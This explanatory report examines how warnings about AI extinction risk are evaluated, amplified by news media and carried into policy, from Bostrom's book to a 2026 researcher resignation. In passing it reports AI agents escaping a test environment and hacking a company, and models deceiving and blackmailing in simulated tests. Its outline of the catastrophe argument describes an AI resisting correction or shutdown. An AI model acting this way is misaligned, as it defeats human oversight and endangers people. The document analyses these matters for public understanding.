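# Public Trust, the Media and Fears About Future AI Risks

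## What makes warnings about future AI risks hard to check?

Warnings about future AI risks are hard to check because they concern harms that AI systems might cause once they become much more capable than they are now. The most serious of these warnings are about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the debate is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists and no AI system has caused an existential catastrophe, so readers have no past cases against which to check either a warning or a dismissal. Many of the warnings come from staff at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which develop the most capable general AI models. Academics, campaigners and politicians repeat or dispute the warnings, and most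 people follow the debate through the news.

### The claims inside one sentence

In September 2026, news outlets in several countries carried some version of the sentence "AI could kill everyone within a decade". It came from two researchers at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote on the social network X that the people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted his post and a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. The sentence in the news combines at least five claims, and each needs a different sort of evidence.

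A warning about future AI implies something about present systems, and a reader could easily take it to be about today's chatbots. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", MyJoyOnline reported. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, also concluded in February that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks the incident made the public readier to listen to Coxon. Researchers can at least collect evidence about present systems, though that evidence can change quickly.

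The next claim is a forecast of what developers will be able to build. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the risk of losing control as partly a matter of such forecasts and partly a matter of propensities, meaning how often and why systems use their abilities. Another claim is about cause, since some chain of events has to lead from a capable system to eight billion deaths, and Hubinger's post did not describe one.

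Some warnings include a probability of disaster, which people in the field call p(doom). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, gives 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, puts the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 50%, according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. These figures are not always comparable, because people define doom differently. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans, while the 10% to 25% given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is for a catastrophic outcome.

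Dates can be similarly ambiguous. Coxon's "end of the decade" falls around 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. The phrase "within the decade" could refer to either date.

### The argument for catastrophe

People who fear a catastrophe generally have one of two routes in mind. On one, humans use AI to do the harm, for instance by getting its help to make a pathogen. On the other, humans lose control of the AI itself. Hubinger's warning concerns the second, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out roughly as follows:

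1. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then he could not eat. An AI system with a slightly wrong goal would likewise do what people asked for and not what they meant.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, gathers resources and guards its goal against change. A capable system would therefore tend to do these things whatever its final goal, a thesis that philosophers call instrumental convergence.
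3. A system that can improve its own intelligence could do so again and again, and pass human ability in a short time. This is recursive self-improvement.
4. Developers notice that the system is not doing what they intended and try to correct it or shut it down. It resists, for the reasons in step 2.
5. If the system is superintelligent by then, it can anticipate whatever they try, and humans do not regain control.

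In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a CNN wire story, Soares describes systems that do not care about people and have a goal that more computers would help them achieve. He argues that, by default and without malice, they would remake the world into one that humans cannot survive.

Some steps have more support than others. Bengio and colleagues report a mild form of the first as an ordinary engineering problem, in which developers may train a model to predict the next word although they want an accurate and helpful product. The two aims only partly overlap. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reported that Anthropic's researchers have also seen models deceive and blackmail in simulated settings, though in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The support for the third and fifth steps is mostly reasoning about systems that nobody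 has built.

### Why others reject it

Some critics see no physical way for software to cause extinction. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that making a virus depends on sequence, temperature and ordering, and that one misplaced piece ruins it. He added that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but laws and supply chain controls keep the weapons rare. Soares thinks such details don't matter, because a superintelligence would find methods humans can't imagine. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in the same story that scientific claims must be open to disproof. It is hard to see what observation could rule out a method that nobody can imagine.

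Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, instead expects capable AI to arrive gradually and countermeasures to keep pace, much as spam filters did with spam. Other optimists reject step 2 and argue that because people design AI, it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals.

Critics also object that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a doomsday computer was "don't build one", and others have argued that a superintelligence would depend on humans for electricity and chips, or that somebody would notice and switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues agree that choices made before a superintelligence exists could matter a great deal. They give little weight to the later chances because they think a system so much cleverer than people could get round them.

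The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell object to the attention extinction receives because they think it distracts people from the harms AI does now. Their objection is mainly about priorities, and it could be right even if the argument for catastrophe were sound. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that concern about current harms has fallen. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.

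In *Why They Disagree*, a paper they have since revised, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. They paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. On average, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causes, 25.7% were about forecasts, 19.0% were about present facts and 11.1% were about values. Present facts made up a larger share of the premises, 38.6%. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually and whether humanity could recover from a failure. The study covers only one podcast, whose guests are not all experts, and what they say on air may not be their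 full reasoning. Still, the finding suggests that checking the facts in a story about AI extinction, though worthwhile, will often not settle the main dispute.

### Risks without a record

Warnings about road deaths are easier to check than warnings about future AI risks because police and hospitals record the deaths, and statisticians divide the total by the population or by the distance people drive. Nobody can say which driver will die next year, but anyone who hears that the roads have become twice as dangerous can check the claim against those rates.

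Extinction caused by AI is an unrealised risk, meaning a harm that people argue is possible but that has never occurred, so nobody can measure how often it happens. The term applies regardless of how likely the harm is.

A risk can sometimes be estimated without a count of past cases. In mature safety-critical industries, systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust assurances of that kind for AI systems.

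Waiting does little to test a warning that gives human extinction a low probability. Survival is only weak evidence against such a warning, and nobody would be left to confirm it if extinction happened. Suppose one expert gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and a reader considers the two equally likely to be right. If humanity is still here in 2036, the reader's confidence in the second expert should rise only from 50% to about 53%, because both experts expected survival.

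Researchers can still look for indirect evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends watching for precursors, such as systems that replicate on their own or resist shutdown. Researchers can measure these behaviours, but they would still need an argument to get from their presence to extinction, or from their absence to safety.

### Relying on testimony

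A reader who cannot count the harm has to rely on what other people say about it. The reader lacks information as well as expertise. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose and how the model did in internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. The companies also have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public. Independent scientists cannot simply repeat the work, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Financial Express reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that internal results had made him more confident that progress could extend into recursive self-improvement. Outsiders could only decide whether to believe him.

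But insiders have not seen the future either, and they often cannot explain why their own models produce a particular output. Coxon reported what his colleagues believe, which he was in a good position to know after three years working at OpenAI and Anthropic. He offered no documents or specific incidents, which is Forlini's main complaint about his post. The post is therefore stronger evidence that people at these companies are afraid than that their fears are justified.

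Trust is a loose word in this field. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found it more than 100 times in the average paper, with meanings that ranged from the reliability of a machine to confidence in institutions. For testimony about an unrealised risk, it helps to distinguish three kinds:

- Trust in honesty is confidence that speakers believe what they say.
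- Trust in competence is confidence that they know the subject they are talking about.
- Trust in judgement is confidence that they weigh incomplete evidence sensibly and reach sound conclusions where knowledge runs out.

A speaker can deserve one kind of trust without the others. Hubinger may be entirely sincere, and he is an expert on how models behave in tests, but the odds of extinction also depend on virology, the security of weapons and the pace of future research. Critics' expertise is limited too, as Xing's knowledge of microbiology is directly relevant to whether today's software could bring about a plague, but much less so to what a superintelligence could do. Readers also cannot tell from credentials alone which experts are wrong. Hinton and LeCun are as technically competent as anyone, yet they disagree so widely that, as Swoboda and colleagues observe, at least one camp of leading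 experts must be fundamentally wrong.

### How news coverage bears on perceived risk

Most of this testimony reaches people through journalists, who choose what to pass on and how to present it. Three concepts from communication and risk research describe what can happen in that process.

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) found a close match between the issues that news outlets stressed during the 1968 US presidential campaign and those that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, named as important. If weeks of stories about Coxon led people to rank extinction above job losses among AI's problems, that would be agenda-setting, even if nobody came to think extinction was more likely. Later researchers added a second level, which concerns the attributes of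 an issue that coverage makes people notice. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied both levels to 21,773 news items, press releases and social media posts about language models in health. The tone was mostly positive, and the risks mentioned were largely about the quality of information.

Framing means presenting an issue so that some causes, consequences or remedies stand out over others. *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (Entman, 1993), the usual reference, describes it as a matter of selection and salience. One journalist can present Hubinger's 10% as proof that governments must restrain reckless companies, and another can present it as an engineering problem that needs more research, even if both quote him word for word.

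*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson and colleagues, 1988) proposes the third concept, that media, institutions and public reactions enlarge or shrink a perceived risk as news of it spreads. Coxon's post had over 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The post gained force from Hubinger's endorsement, from interviews and from the singer Sheryl Crow, who urged her Instagram followers to take it seriously.

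Concern about a risk can be amplified, in this sense, without being exaggerated. Researchers can compare fear of road accidents with the number of deaths. No such number exists for a risk that has not occurred, so surveys can show that concern about AI extinction has grown, but not whether it is too high or too low.

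## How did warnings of AI catastrophe reach governments?

Warnings of AI catastrophe have mostly reached governments by the same route. A specialist wrote a long argument, and somebody shortened it to a sentence or a number. Well-known people endorsed the short version, an intermediary with access to officials took it to them, and the officials put some of it into a speech or a document. Some warnings did not go through every step, and at least two presidents came across the idea in a film.

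Showing that a warning reached a government is much easier than showing that it changed anything. A politician who quotes a warning has heard it, but may be using it to support a decision already made for other reasons. Evidence of influence is stronger when an official gives the warning as the reason for doing something new, or when an official text reuses its wording.

### A book and its endorsers

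The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. The book argues that a superintelligence could end up in control of the future, and that people would have to work out how to control it before building it. Bostrom wrote in the preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong.

In August Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter without mentioning the doubts in its preface, and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". By October he was calling AI "our biggest existential threat" and comparing work on it to summoning a demon. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) still quote those remarks in their critical review of academic writing on existential risk from AI.

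There is little evidence that the physicist Stephen Hawking got the idea of AI catastrophe from Bostrom's book, though people often name him beside Musk as one of its endorsers. Hawking and three other scientists published a warning in *The Independent* in May 2014, two months before the book came out. They mentioned Bostrom's institute at Oxford as one of the few places that studied the problem. Hawking made the idea famous, and his better-known remark, that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", came in a BBC interview that December.

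Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation, repeats a report that Bostrom's book inspired the gift. The dissertation also wrongly calls the institute Bostrom's, so it is weak evidence for that claim.

Two years of endorsements by famous people brought the warnings to the White House's attention. Its October 2016 report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, considered superintelligence but concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy.

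### The letter that asked for a pause

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not stop. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, pointed out in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that the letter did not ask for an end to AI development.

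More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) covered its launch. Fortune noted that the letter called for a "verifiable" pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. OpenAI had not disclosed the size of GPT-4 or the computing power used to train it, so a rival could not have been sure whether its next model was more powerful than GPT-4.

No leading developer paused. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk, who had signed the letter and incorporated his own AI company in the same month, said in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause". Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies either. Six months after the letter, Albergotti (2023) observed in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only sped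 up their adoption of AI.

Tegmark still considered the letter a success because he thought it had made the dangers of AI a mainstream subject, according to The Decoder. His organization, the Future of Life Institute, went further in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), crediting the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. It listed the developments since then: a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls that showed public concern. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, was less impressed, writing on the same page that "No new laws have passed."

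Most of the events on the institute's list came after the letter, which does not show that the letter caused them. ChatGPT had been released four months before the letter, so politicians would have had reason to hold hearings about AI even without the letter. The European Commission had already proposed its AI law in 2021. The institute also had an interest in claiming credit.

One response is better evidence because it mentions the letter directly. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two who led work on the AI law, publicly answered the letter's call for a pause. They found some of the letter alarmist but agreed that very powerful AI needed political attention. Instead of a pause, they asked the presidents of the United States and the European Commission to convene a world summit.

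### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its statement on 30 May 2023. Unlike the pause letter, the statement asked for no particular policy. Its single sentence calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* to one sentence. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that he had not wanted to dilute the message by pushing "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". The statement's preface adds that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The centre first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, and it then spread to the large AI companies. More than 350 people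 signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

A text this short leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to check it, including a date, a probability and an account of how extinction would happen. A scientist who puts the chance at 1% and wants more research could sign it, and so could one who puts it at 50% and wants a ban. The long list of names shows that many well-informed people took the risk seriously, but not that they agreed about its size or cause.

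The statement's meaning also shifted almost at once. The signatories had ranked extinction from AI with nuclear war as a priority, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". These claims differ, because people can reasonably give high priority to an unlikely disaster if it would be bad enough. The second claim spread, and a week later the headline of LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023) attributed it to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who had said that he wanted to avoid "scaremongering".

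On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the sentence in full to the European Parliament in her annual address (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She introduced it as a warning from hundreds of "leading AI developers, academics and experts" and added no caveat. She did not mention that Yann LeCun and the leaders of Meta had declined to sign, or that some experts thought the danger remote. Three days earlier, she had cited the signatories' commercial position in the warning's favour. "It is telling", she said in her *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023), that even the makers of AI were calling for regulation.

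In von der Leyen's speech, the quotation comes just before a passage on the AI Act, a law the Commission had proposed two years before either open letter. She wanted Parliament and the member states to adopt it quickly, and the quotation added urgency. The warning may have had more to do with her newer call for a global panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Bareis and colleagues cite the speech as a sign that the catastrophe narrative is "materializing in policy decisions", but it supports a weaker claim, that the narrative had become useful to a politician trying to get a policy passed.

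### How Britain came to hold a summit

The British case is better documented, because several of the people who passed on the warning held positions close to the prime minister. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023, and the official account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The companies had brought this language to Downing Street six days before the one-sentence statement made it public.

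Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind, a company that built the technology, and he both signed the statement and advised the government on AI. In June he appeared beside Sunak at the opening of London Tech Week. Asked whether there was an existential risk, Sunak talked about jobs, misuse and "very significant risks that some would call existential", according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

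Matt Clifford, a technology investor and another adviser, told a television interviewer that AI could help create cyber and biological weapons that killed many people, perhaps within two years. He added that without global regulation there could also be systems that humans struggled to control. The headline of The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) mentioned the weapons and the two-year timeframe but not the warning about control.

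Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned about the race to "God-like AI" in a *Financial Times* essay in April, became chair of the government's new AI taskforce in June.

The government first responded to the statement with reassurance. Sunak told broadcasters that people would be concerned by the reports and that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. The government had set out a light-touch approach to AI rules in March, and Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, doubted that this approach suited the threat the experts described. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

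Rishi Sunak's speech of 26 October, published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), used the same sentence as von der Leyen's but added qualifications that hers did not. He said that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk, that he did not want to be alarmist and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he also said that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's biggest developers warned of such risks.

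That is fairly strong evidence of influence, because Sunak gave the warning as a reason and then announced something new. The government had set up its £100 million taskforce in April partly to build British capability in AI. He now said that a new AI Safety Institute would test models for dangers ranging from bias to the most extreme risks. He had other motives too, since he told the audience that leadership on safety would attract jobs and investment. The warnings also did not change his position on legislation, as he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

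The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November, and the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or not. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and it does not mention a pause. The signatories promised to keep talking, study the risks together and develop national policies.

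The governments probably could not have agreed on anything much stronger. On the same day, US Vice President Kamala Harris used a speech in London to widen "existential" to cover harms AI was already causing. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, she asked, is that not existential for him?

The Bletchley summit led to one lasting document, the *International AI Safety Report*. The countries there asked Bengio, who had signed both the letter and the statement, to lead this scientific report.

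### From declarations into law

Some of the declaration's wording later appeared in legislation. The declaration warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the EU's AI Act, which lawmakers adopted in 2024, uses the same phrase in a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede a law's binding articles. The recital attributes it to "international approaches". Evidence that a warning reached lawmakers is rarely more direct than this, although the 2021 proposal for the Act was already well advanced by the time of the declaration, and the phrase imposes no duty on anyone.

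The EU also recruited people who had issued the warnings. Bareis and colleagues note that in 2024 Bengio became chair of one of the groups that drafted the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The finished code of July 2025 names loss of control as one of four risks that the largest developers should assess. The others concern weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

In California, the same ideas first failed and then partly succeeded. Bareis and colleagues describe the Center for AI Safety as a co-drafter of SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of the largest models and made developers liable for catastrophes. "Extinction" is hard to use as a legal term, so the bill referred to "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models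 by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Very little of Bostrom's scenario remained by this stage, but legislators now had a threshold that a regulator could apply. According to Bareis and colleagues, critics also complained that bills like SB 1047 distract from immediate harms. That complaint is weaker against SB 53, because its threshold can also be met by accidents that don't involve superintelligence.

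### AI 2027 and the vice president

By early 2025, some governments had become less interested in the risk of AI catastrophe. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at that February's summit in Paris, the third in the Bletchley series. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that AI was comparable to the steam engine and that excessive regulation could kill it (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*).

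*AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, appeared two months later. It narrates the next few years of AI development almost month by month, as an American company automates its own research and races a Chinese rival. In one ending AI kills everyone, and in the other a small group gains control over the world. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it ran to about 50 pages and was the authors' best guess at each moment, not a story invented to be interesting. Unlike most of these warnings, it was written to be vivid from the start and did not rely on others to shorten it, but most people still know it by the year in its title.

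The intermediary was the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast in an episode published on 15 May as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). The following week Douthat published an interview with Vance, who said that he had not listened to the episode but had "read the paper of the guy that you had on". Vance did not give the title, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, because Douthat's guest had been Kokotajlo. He did not say how closely he had read it or whether he found it convincing.

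Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He said that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

In his answer, Vice President Vance treated a pause as a serious question, which Kokotajlo's side could count as progress. But he also went straight to the race with China and used it as a reason not to stop. That race drives much of the plot of *AI 2027*, where it was meant as a warning. Vance quite possibly took it as a description of the situation, though he could have got that view from almost anyone in Washington.

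Much of Douthat's interview with Vance was about subjects other than existential risk. According to Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, Douthat at one point set that risk aside to ask how people would cope with feeling obsolete, and Vance replied that higher productivity was good.

Writers have since used Vance's remark as a credential for the scenario. Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced the group's next essay, which proposes slowing the race to superintelligence, and mentioned that Vance had read the scenario. Rodriguez and Cox also mentioned this in their summary of a podcast about that essay. It is fair evidence of the scenario's reach, but readers may infer more from it.

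There is no sign that the scenario changed policy. The White House's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, mainly aimed to remove obstacles to American development. In a podcast interview reported in September 2026, Vance spoke of "really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI practices. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) linked the remark to the personification of AI and certain uses of it, a different worry from Kokotajlo's, and contrasted it with the administration's support for deregulation.

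### Presidents at the cinema

Fiction can reach a president without the help of endorsers or advisers. In the best-known case, which has little to do with superintelligence, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983. In the film a teenager breaks into a military computer, and the machine nearly starts a nuclear war. Fred Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory*, his 2016 history of cyber conflict. A few days later Reagan described the plot to a meeting of officials and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, his most senior military officer, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey made enquiries and told him a week later, "Mr President, the problem is much worse than you think."

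Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. Kaplan's account depends partly on what people remembered decades later, but it gives a specific sequence of events that ends in an official document. The film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had warned in 1967 about break-ins to shared computers. Ware's paper had been available for 16 years before the film prompted a president to ask about the problem. The directive dealt with intruders but not with the film's other idea, a machine with its own control over the missiles.

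In 2023, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, at Camp David. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" after the film. The remark appeared on 30 October, the day Biden signed a long executive order on AI. It suggests that Biden was already concerned, so it is weak evidence that the film inspired the order.

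Reed did not say that, and the dates make it unlikely. Biden met the heads of the AI companies in May, two months before the film opened in July. Later in July, seven companies agreed to voluntary safety commitments that had been under negotiation since before the film's release. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and its definition of such models included the ability to evade human control through deception. Specialists had already been pressing that concern on the White House for months.

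Vessey could answer Reagan's question because the computers existed and his staff could check whether outsiders could get into them. Biden's staff could not have run the same check on a rogue superintelligence, so a film about one could make the president more worried without leading to a comparable test of whether he should be. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

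## How does one warning become a news event?

Several people had left AI companies with similar warnings before Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, and some of them were far better known. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counted his resignation from Anthropic as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement since 2023. Coxon was 27 and had worked at the company for four months, but his resignation thread on X drew more than 170 million views. Within days, the heads of several AI companies were calling for the industry to slow down.

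### Why editors ran the story

A news editor can easily check that a named employee has resigned and said AI might kill everyone, but cannot check whether it will. Axios told readers that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise" but reported them because it thought members of Congress should know what the makers of AI believe.

Coxon's story had other features that editors look for. He had worked at two leading companies, and he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have started to vest. He had written a sentence short enough for a headline, and Evan Hubinger soon supplied a number. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, so reporters could also point to a recent incident.

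Earlier warnings also came from insiders who resigned and had a memorable line, but they spread much less, so these features were evidently not enough. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Leike's post got 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post got about one million views in 48 hours.

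Explanations for the difference vary. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon told WIRED it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to the recent escapes of AI agents from test environments. Amrith Ramkumar, who broke the story for The Wall Street Journal, said on PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that he thought it was mainly because Coxon was quitting the industry. Forlini gives more weight to Hubinger's quick agreement. Lichtenberg adds that Americans were more receptive to bad news about AI companies because they had turned against data centres earlier in the year.

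Ramkumar's explanation is probably the weakest, because his article mentions a researcher who left Anthropic earlier in 2026 to study poetry. The others are plausible, but nobody can tell how much each mattered. Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg describes research on information cascades, in which people copy what others visibly endorse instead of using their own judgement. A post can set one off because enough people happened to see it early.

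### The first two days

Coxon gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted anything, Gizmodo reported. In the article, which To Vima republished, he said things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. Reports give two dates for his thread because he posted it on the evening of Tuesday 8 September in the United States, when it was already 9 September in Europe.

According to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*, he told CNN that he had revised the thread several times with a friend and hoped it would go a little viral. He says he asked only about ten people to share it. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, shared it with his 50,000 followers within ten minutes.

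Hubinger replied that night that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher at Anthropic, added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Reporters had previously had only a departing employee's account of what his colleagues thought, and now two current employees had confirmed it under their own names. Ramkumar pointed out on PBS News Hour that they could just as easily have distanced themselves from Coxon.

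The thread had more than 70 million views when that programme went out on 9 September, and more than 150 million when Forlini wrote the following afternoon. Kleine Zeitung later reported that 171 million people had read the post, which is a mistake because X counts views and one person can view a post several times.

The thread's view count is also a poor guide to the amount of news coverage. There appears to be no published count of that coverage, but Fortune (2026) alone published at least four pieces about Coxon on 9 and 10 September.

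Coxon spoke to Axios on the Wednesday and had also given interviews to CNN, WIRED and CBS News by the end of Thursday. Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, reported that a communications firm linked to AI safety advocates had helped to arrange his appearances. It cited two people familiar with the matter and an email it had seen, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel went further in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), alleging an orchestrated campaign of media manipulation.

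People who want publicity often get help with it, so what Pirate Wires found is fairly ordinary, and it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Coxon's denial is more awkward for him. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with third parties on the campaign, Coxon answered "Not at all". That is hard to reconcile with the report about the firm, or with his own account of revising the thread with a friend and asking people to share it.

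### One story in many outlets

Most of the later articles drew on the thread, the replies from Anthropic staff and the same handful of interviews. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* combined the thread with what Coxon had told CNN, The Wall Street Journal and WIRED. Mint based much of its article on Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the interview in which Coxon discussed his shares. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) took the CNN interview from a report by TMZ, a celebrity news site.

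Hindustan Times' long profile, *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, described Coxon as a "math whiz in tortoiseshell glasses". The Greek site Newsit then published a profile, *Τζέικομπ Κόξον*, that follows it almost sentence by sentence for long stretches and also mentions the glasses.

Such rewriting is routine, and it brings a story to people who would never see the original. But a warning that appears in ten outlets has not been independently checked ten times. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call the danger an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so we can't judge whether Coxon was right by the size of his audience.

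People who rejected the warning also helped to spread it. The technology writer Brian Merchant does not believe that AI will exterminate humanity, but he argued in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) that the idea might help fuel the movement against big technology companies.

A warning can even be recorded in a database of AI dangers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, hosts a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (OECD, 2026), classifies the resignation as an AI hazard, although its explanation says that no harm had occurred. An AI system wrote that explanation, and the page warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view. A researcher who counted such entries to see whether AI was becoming more dangerous would partly be counting warnings.

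### What changed on the way to the headline

Coxon's most quoted sentence was about what other people in the industry believed. The Hindustan Times headline *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* presented it as his own forecast about AI. The change is small, because Coxon shares the fear and told WIRED that there could be a catastrophe within a few years.

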